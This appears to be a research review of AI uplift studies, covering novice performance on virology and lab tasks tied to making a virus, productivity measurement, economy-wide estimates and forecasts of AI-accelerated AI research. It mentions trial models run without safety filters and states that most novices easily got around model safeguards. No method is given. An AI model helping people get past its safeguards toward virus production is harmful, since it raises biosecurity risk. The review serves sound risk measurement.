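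Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

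Novices with AI still usually did worse than the best model alone. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25% and models alone scored 49%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. That makes sense when the model is usually right and the user can't tell when it's wrong. Novices with AI did better than the best model alone on the short-answer benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 28% to its 21%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

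AI didn't help novices on one long virology problem. They scored 53% with it and 58% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the work AI would have saved. If so, the large gains elsewhere may come partly from AI finding information that a novice would struggle to find with a search engine.

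The study covers many questions but had few participants. Ten people without a science background did the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

### Biology in a laboratory

The third kind of test requires people to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Everyone had internet access and received four hours of training in using AI. After the training, 77 were chosen at random to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google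 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants had a goal for each task but no instructions. Three core tasks, done with harmless materials, represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site also published the rates for each task. The odds ratios in this table come from those rounded figures:

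| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.6 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.5 |

No single difference is statistically significant among all participants. The difference in cell culture comes closest, and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But attendance was measured after random assignment, so this comparison could be biased by the kind of selection that Lee's bounds address.

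Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks, apart from the warm-up, into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results for the steps aren't independent, because a person has to complete the early steps to reach the later ones. But they suggest that AI helped people get started and keep going, even if few finished.

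*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a result in the same direction. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the ChatGPT group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

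### The estimate for a typical task

With so few people finishing, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. In simplified form, it is

log odds of success = αⱼ + uᵢ + βⱼ × AIᵢ

Here αⱼ measures how easy task j is, uᵢ measures how skilled person i is, AIᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest, and βⱼ is AI's effect on task j. The model treats the five effects as draws from one common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks. To predict the result for an unseen task, the model draws a new task and new participants from the fitted distributions, then compares success rates with and without AI.

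The estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. Hong and colleagues conclude that a ratio above 2.62 is unlikely for a typical task of this kind.

That conclusion assumes there is no reason to expect AI to help more or less with the unseen task than with the five in the trial. The assumption fails for a task that consists mostly of finding published information, because AI might help with it as much as it did in the computer study. Five tasks, one of them a warm-up, are also too few to estimate well how much AI's effect varies, so the width of the interval depends partly on the model's assumptions. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned, although the other models they tried gave similar combined estimates.

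The ratio also depends on how hard the new task is. If AI multiplies the odds of success by 1.6, the success rate on a task that 10% of people complete without AI rises to 15%, a ratio of 1.5. On a task that 80% complete without AI, it rises to 86%, a ratio of 1.08.

The 1.42 estimate also doesn't apply to a whole project. If AI made each of three unrelated tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, a project that required all three would be 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely to succeed. But people who succeeded at one laboratory task were more likely to succeed at another. Only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If cloning were unrelated to both, multiplying the success rates for cloning and virus production would give the expected share of people who completed all three core tasks, which is 2.9% of the AI group (0.18 × 0.16) and 2.2% of the other group (0.12 ×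 0.18). The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, probably because a few capable people did well at everything. The model accounts for differences in skill, and its estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Low statistical power explains much of the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts had also expected a large effect. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it are therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and no evidence that it does harm.

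But chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the laboratory and the computer tasks. Some laboratory tasks were too easy for AI to triple the success rate, but that isn't the full explanation either, because the gap also appears in odds ratios, which have no such ceiling. All five laboratory odds ratios in the table are below 2, while the interval for the computer tasks starts at 2.63. This comparison is only suggestive, because the participants and tasks were different and each laboratory figure is uncertain.

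The evidence is mixed on whether manual skill explains this result. A chatbot can't handle lab equipment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which supposedly depends on skills people learn from a mentor, and least with cloning, where participants had to work out which materials to use.

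The problem with cloning seems to have been wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. In early trials at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio kept telling novices to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. An expert would ignore that advice, but a novice might spend a long time looking for the button.

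Some participants may also have used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Heavier users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that better use wouldn't help, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

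Wrong answers and novices' inability to spot them probably explain much of the gap, at least for cloning. Manual skill must matter too, but the trial provides less evidence for it than one might expect. Active Site could test the two explanations by giving some participants an expert's written answers instead of a model's. If they still failed, the problem would be carrying out the advice.

### Why later users may do better

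All of these studies tested people who had recently received a tool, often with a time limit. Novices in the laboratory had eight weeks, and those with AI had generally got further by the end. With another month, some people in either group might have finished. Practice should help too, although in this trial experience seems to have lowered people's opinion of AI. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

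Models have changed more than users since the Active Site trial. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the trial's last weeks, and models released since are much more capable. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, a task the models in their trial did badly. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could make possible, a warning that matters for risk thresholds.

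In other ways, the trial may have been easier than real use. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and harmless materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. Someone working alone would first have to find equipment and supplies, and would probably have to get past the filters that the trial had switched off. But filters may not be much of an obstacle, since 90% of the participants with AI in the computer study showed no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards.

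Researchers can update part of the chain without running a new trial. They could send the first messages from the medical trial's participants to a current model and count how often its replies include a relevant condition or a question about the missing symptoms. This would be cheap, and would test the model on messages that ordinary people wrote. But it wouldn't show how those people would have answered the model's questions, or whether they would have recognized the right condition in its replies.

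## From time saved to value produced

Most trials so far assign a set task and measure whether, or how fast, people complete it. At work, people choose many of their own tasks, and they choose differently once AI makes some of them faster. A programmer who saves an hour on bug fixes may spend it building a dashboard that nobody requested. A researcher can measure the saved hour correctly and still not know how much more the programmer's work is worth.

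### Three measures of uplift

In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes three quantities that people call uplift. Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day if AI didn't exist, and new tasks are those the same person chooses knowing that it does. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the formulas. If task j takes bⱼ hours before AI and aⱼ hours after, and the person does it mⱼ times a day before and nⱼ times after, then

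uplift on old tasks = Σ bⱼmⱼ / Σ aⱼmⱼ

uplift on new tasks = Σ bⱼnⱼ / Σ aⱼnⱼ

uplift in value = u(n) / u(m)

Here u is the value of a whole day's work, such as the profit it brings in. Where value has no natural unit, uplift in value can instead mean the number of hours the person would have needed before AI to produce equally valuable work, divided by the number of hours they worked with AI.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and needs one hour to write either a document or a pull request. Before AI, the engineer writes four of each per day. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is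 12/8, or +50%. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or +41%.

In a second case, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after, and everything else is the same:

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

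When AI doubles the speed of some tasks, an analyst who uses the wrong measure is off by less than ten percentage points. At a fivefold speedup, the error can exceed the old-task uplift.

### Why value lies in between, and when it doesn't

Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, the order in the table always holds:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Comparing the engineer's choices with the alternatives shows that value rose by at least a third and at most half. With AI, the old work takes six hours, so the engineer could do a third more of it in eight hours, worth 5.33. The engineer prefers four documents and eight pull requests, so these must be worth at least 5.33. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new work in eight hours, worth 3.77, but chose four of each, worth 4. The value therefore can't have risen by more than half. Economists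 have known this result since the 1920s from cost-of-living indices, which can be calculated using either the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now.

The argument assumes that the engineer tries to produce as much value as possible and knows how much AI speeds up each task. It also assumes that producing a third more of everything is worth a third more. If the employer can use only a limited amount of software, value may rise by less than the old-task uplift.

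Mistaken beliefs about where AI helps can reverse the order. Suppose AI halves the time for pull requests, but the engineer thinks it helps with documents and so spends six hours on those and two on pull requests. The day now yields six documents and four pull requests. Uplift on new tasks is 10/8, or +25%, which is below the +33% for old tasks, and value rises only 22%. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work, so this kind of mistake seems plausible. People may also use AI on tasks where it doesn't help yet, to learn how to use it.

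METR thinks its developer trials probably measured something between the first and third quantities. That seems right, since the developers chose tasks knowing they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches gets a nicer car, but gains less than the difference between the old prices, because the driver didn't think the Cadillac was worth the extra money. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

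One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth months of his time.

Such tasks can make the new-task measure almost meaningless. Suppose a dashboard takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and an engineer spends one hour of an eight-hour day on it. The day's work would have taken 47 hours without AI, an uplift of 5.9 times. But AI hasn't sped up anything the engineer used to do, so there is no uplift on old tasks. We can infer from the engineer's choices only that the dashboard is worth between one and 40 hours of other work. If it is worth an hour and a half, the value of the day has risen by 6%.

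It could also be worth 39 hours. A thorough security check that a small firm could never afford is also a new task, and it might be the most valuable thing AI does for that firm. We can't tell the security check from the dashboard using time data alone.

### Hulten's theorem

Estimates for a whole economy usually rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, if one part of production becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by that part's share of costs times the improvement. For example, if writing tests takes 10% of a team's time and becomes 2% faster, output rises by about 0.2%. How the team rearranges its work hardly affects the result when the change is this small.

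Large changes are different, because people may shift a lot of time towards or away from the faster task. A common extension is

gain in output ≈ s × ln(β)

where s is the task's share of time, β is the speedup, and the gain is in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small. This version assumes that the share stays the same. In economists' terms, it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity, ε, measures how readily people switch between tasks when the relative time costs change. With a constant elasticity other than 1, and s measured before AI, the formula is

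output after / output before = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1)]^(1/(ε−1))

Cunningham calculates what a fivefold speedup on 10% of working time would be worth:

| Elasticity of substitution | If the 10% was measured before AI | If it was measured after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no switching) | +8.7% | +40% |
| 0.5 | +12% | +26% |
| 1 (constant time shares) | +17.5% | +17.5% |
| 2 (easy switching) | +40% | +8.7% |

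When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and the ones AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. When it is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and people move to the faster work. The columns run in opposite directions because a 10% share of time after AI corresponds to different shares before AI, depending on the elasticity. If people switch easily, they spent much less than 10% of their time on the task before AI, so there was little existing work to speed up.

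A company that records hours before and after adopting AI can estimate its own elasticity. Suppose coding took half of the hours before AI, and AI makes it twice as fast. If coding's share then rises to 60%, the implied elasticity is about 1.6 and output is up 46%. If the share falls to 40%, the elasticity is about 0.4 and output is up 37%. The old-task uplift is 33% in both cases. But the method assumes that the team divides its time well and that "coding" means the same kind of work before and after. It also can't measure the value of a task that nobody did before.

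### Two estimates for the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He put the share of the economy's tasks that could be profitably automated at about 4.6%, and the average reduction in their total cost at 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% for the decade. He derived the cost figure from a 27% average effect on labour, which, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), he took from early studies of call-centre work and writing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) adds that such tasks are relatively easy for AI, so Acemoglu expected smaller savings on complex work.

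That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs describe chatbots from 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* replaces the 27% with 175%, based on experiments in which each year of model progress cut task times by 8%. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, this makes the answer about 6.5 times as large. But Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, and 175% is far from small, so the result depends more on how people rearrange their work.

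Anthropic took its inputs from 100,000 real conversations with its chatbot Claude. For each task, Claude estimated how long a professional would take without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and AI cut that by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's list of what people do in each occupation. By METR's account, the tasks on which people regularly used Claude made up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages. This gives 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18, which METR gives as roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, that is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reports AI could add to US labour productivity growth.

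This estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that models stop improving, and Anthropic doesn't offer it as a forecast. The time estimates behind it are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude also has no data on the time a user spends checking or rewriting an answer after the chat ends.

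### Why 80% is probably too high

METR thinks the result is more likely an overestimate of uplift in value than a lower bound, even though the 11% comes from a list of old tasks, because each entry in O*NET covers many different jobs. One entry is preparing reports, memos, letters and other documents. Suppose an office worker spent ten hours a week on it before AI, including two turning finished source material into memos, and Claude makes only that part five times as fast. The same work then takes 8.4 hours, a speedup of 1.19. If every entry were like this, the calculation would give 0.11 × ln(1.19), or about 2%.

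The worker may now write many more easy memos, so the whole entry still takes ten hours. The time shares then look constant, as the formula assumes, and nearly every memo in Anthropic's sample shows a fivefold speedup. But the extra memos may be worth little. METR points out that if people switch enough within an entry, even an enormous speedup on the observed tasks can come with almost no gain in value.

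Selection on gains also matters here, because a translator may give Claude a routine letter but translate a difficult contract without it. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomized trials have typically found time savings below 80%.

In January 2026 Anthropic revised the calculation using a million conversations and a similar number of records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The results, in percentage points of annual productivity growth, show how much depends on the assumptions:

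| Assumption | Added growth per year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Time savings reduced for tasks where Claude fails | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 between tasks within an occupation | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 and reduced for failures | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting rare tasks too | About 5 |

The last row matters most. A larger sample contains more kinds of task, including some that appear only 15 times in a million conversations. If the calculation counts all of those tasks as sped up throughout the economy, the estimate nearly triples. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations and says it chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent support for that figure. Using different elasticities doesn't solve METR's problem either,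 because the calculation still treats all the work within an O*NET entry as equally sped up.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, come closer to solving this problem. They treat each contract review as a separate item that somebody does either with or without AI, so a speedup on some reviews doesn't apply to the rest. But they assume the gain for each item instead of measuring it. They present three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is, in which GDP in 2030 is between 1.6% and 32% higher than it would be without AI.

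### METR's own transcripts

METR tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Depending on the person, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI.

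The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, since much of the work was optional. In a check of eight pull requests by one employee, work that the employee wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The judge's time estimates were also usually longer than people's, partly because METR's staff specialise in their work and do it faster than a generic engineer would.

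Most Claude Code users don't spend the whole day with it. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at a fourfold speedup and spends four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher also coded for four hours a day before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of only 1.6 times.

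The bound is approximate because some errors could make it too low. The transcripts leave out other AI tools, which might have saved more time, though METR doubts that they did for these seven people. There are only 34 human estimates to check the judge against, and typical errors are a factor of two to three, so the method can distinguish a tenfold time saving from none, but probably not a threefold saving from a twofold one.

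### Asking people about value

METR has also asked workers about value directly. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. When METR asked how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI, the median answer was three times. It also asked three questions about value, such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

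The gap is in the direction the inequality predicts, and METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. A researcher who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if nobody needed the website.

The levels are less trustworthy than the gap. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People who enjoy AI, or have thought a lot about it, were probably more likely to answer. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200, which may have attracted some people with less interest in AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers in the first trial had overestimated their own gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed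 at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

A twofold gain in value is possible for people who use AI as much as these respondents do, but the survey is weak evidence for it. METR recommends that AI companies ask such questions of managers, who have more reason to care about the value of the work than about how quickly it gets done.

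### From code to products

Records of finished products don't depend on people's opinions of their own work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, developers made 180% more commits (the small bundles of changes programmers save as they work), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

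Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks that are substitutes for other work. These views are compatible, because a programmer can easily swap one coding task for another but can't replace a review with more code. Both effects make the number of commits a poor measure of value.

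Even 30% may overstate the value produced. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew moderately overall, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months didn't grow. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be useful without having customers.

### Firms and national accounts

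Surveys of firms show even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three. According to aleximas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, but the study's data end in 2024, before coding agents were common.

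Economists disagree about whether AI is visible in US national statistics. The same review reports that Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, agreed with Erik Brynjolfsson in early 2026 that it probably is, after revised data showed productivity growing 2.8% in a year. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that the effect so far appears small and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

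The latest figures don't settle the question. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as the average since 1947 that Anthropic cites (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It grew faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but single quarters vary a lot.

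Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while national growth stays modest. That is plausible, but few people use AI heavily enough for their gains to show up in national growth anyway. The executives in the firm survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If workers who earn 3% of all wages had doubled the value of their work, the economy's output would be about 2% higher by the constant-share formula. Over three years that is 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

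## Forecasts built on benchmark and uplift results

National statistics describe the past few years, but investors, governments and AI companies mostly ask about the next few. A forecast applies an effect measured today to a later date, so it is a transport problem in which the study and the target differ in time. In a selection diagram, S then stands for the date and has arrows into the AI system, the users' skill, the tasks people choose and how they would work without AI. The forecaster has to estimate how much each of these will change, often with only its past changes as a guide.

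### What changes between measurement and prediction

Better models increase uplift, and practice probably does too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the more users knew about their subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The study compared different people, so it is only indirect evidence that one person gains more as they learn. Other companies build tools around a model in the months after its release. METR gives this as one reason the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory may understate what the same models can do in real use.

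Other changes reduce the effect. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so the same help produces less progress later. Newcomers to a codebase become veterans, who may gain less from AI.

The choice of baseline can raise or lower the estimated speedup. Suppose a job takes a programmer 10 hours by hand and 8 with today's AI. A year later, a better model and more practice with AI have cut the 8 hours to 4, but the programmer is out of practice at working by hand and would now need 12. For a manager thinking of cancelling the AI licences, the speedup is 12/4 = 3. For a buyer who would otherwise keep the old model, it is 8/4 = 2. For a forecaster who wants to know how much faster work is than before AI, it is 10/4 = 2.5. This last figure is getting harder to measure because more and more of METR's developers refuse to work without AI.

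### From faster coding to faster research

Many forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research would bring better models sooner. The simplest calculation starts from the share of research time s that goes on coding and the factor β by which AI speeds coding up:

research speedup = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/β]

If coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it five times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.08) = 1.47. If AI makes coding only twice as fast, the factor is 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. So a forecaster who assumes a fivefold coding speedup when the true one is twofold overestimates the coding speedup by 150% but the research speedup by only 18%. The error is smaller for research because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before, and even instant coding would speed up research by a factor of no more than 1.67.

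An error in the share of time spent on coding can do as much harm. If coding becomes five times faster, a share of 30% gives an overall speedup of 1.32, while a share of 50% gives 1.67. It matters even more whether the share was measured before or after the speedup. If researchers spend 40% of their time on coding after the fivefold speedup, the same work would previously have taken 0.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 times as long.

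The formula also assumes a fixed mix of work, in which every hour's worth of old coding still needs the same amount of reading, planning and discussion. In practice, researchers may run more experiments because the code for them is now cheap. The formula with an elasticity of substitution, used earlier for whole economies, shows how much this matters when coding took 40% of the time before AI:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast |
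|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 1 (constant time shares) | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| 2 (easy switching) | 1.40 | 2.60 |

For a twofold speedup the choice of elasticity hardly matters. For a fivefold one it matters more than most errors in the trial would.

Data on code output can help choose between the rows. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output for the second quarter of 2026, which Thomas Kwa analyzes in a July note from METR (2026). If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and the mix of work were fixed, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that people have changed what they do or that a line of code is worth less than it was. With constant time shares and lines of equal worth, overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83, and every standard model in the note gives more than 2. Kwa says that others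 at METR disagree. The assumption that lines are of equal worth is the doubtful one, since commits on GitHub grew far more than releases did.

Faster researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, research speedups of 1.47 and 1.25 become software speedups of 1.24 and 1.13. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If this extra training compute normally accounts for half of progress, overall progress is 1.12 or 1.07 times as fast. A milestone that was two years away then arrives in about 21.5 or 22.5 months. Mistaking a twofold coding speedup for a fivefold one therefore brings the forecast forward by about a month, as long as faster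 progress doesn't itself produce a larger speedup.

Errors grow when a forecaster reasons in the other direction, from overall progress to labour uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from an estimate that AI has roughly doubled one company's overall progress and asks how much faster its researchers must be working. Software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten because researchers have also been using up easy ideas faster. She stresses that this means everyone doing everything ten times as fast, which hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve. If half of normal progress comes from software, the same steps would give a labour uplift of about 2.6 for an overall speedup of 1.3, and 25 for a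 speedup of 3.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times as its estimates of uplift changed. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier models had, largely because it assumed smaller research speedups before that point. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

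These forecasts relied on METR's time horizon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named two large weaknesses of that input in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree about whether the trend will steepen. The three forecasters now prefer to use coding uplift. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the uplift they expect from an automated coder.

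With this method, a steady bias in reported uplift does much less harm than one that grows as AI becomes more fashionable. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff report an uplift of 2 and then, six months later, 3, so that (uplift − 1) doubles every six months. If full automation corresponds to an uplift of 33, it is four doublings, or 24 months, away. If staff exaggerate (uplift − 1) by a factor of two at both dates, the doubling time stays the same and the forecast is only six months too early. If instead the first report was accurate but the second should have been 2.5, the doubling time is about ten months and automation is about 45 months away.

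In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have only the AI than only the best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the superhuman researcher, and he gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

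The main reason was an estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project derived this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of 1.7 is a fair reading of these figures, because attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives 1.8, and doing the same on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74.

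METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published case depends mainly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and therefore on benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

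Lifland and colleagues put the estimate through several methods, which give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
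| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is the best argument for the forecast. They make different assumptions about how progress continues, and most ignore further speedup from automation, so the progress they predict could be too slow. Uplift is also closer to what the forecasters want to know than a time horizon is. But the rows are far from independent, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company, and two or three depend on its staff's self-reports.

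Staff reports of uplift are weak evidence. Cotra reports that Anthropic's employees informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12, which is consistent with her own figure of ten. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said it learned little from a staff survey because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic published neither the exact question used in another survey nor how long people spent answering it. If some respondents meant coding speed and others meant the value of their work, the average has no clear meaning.

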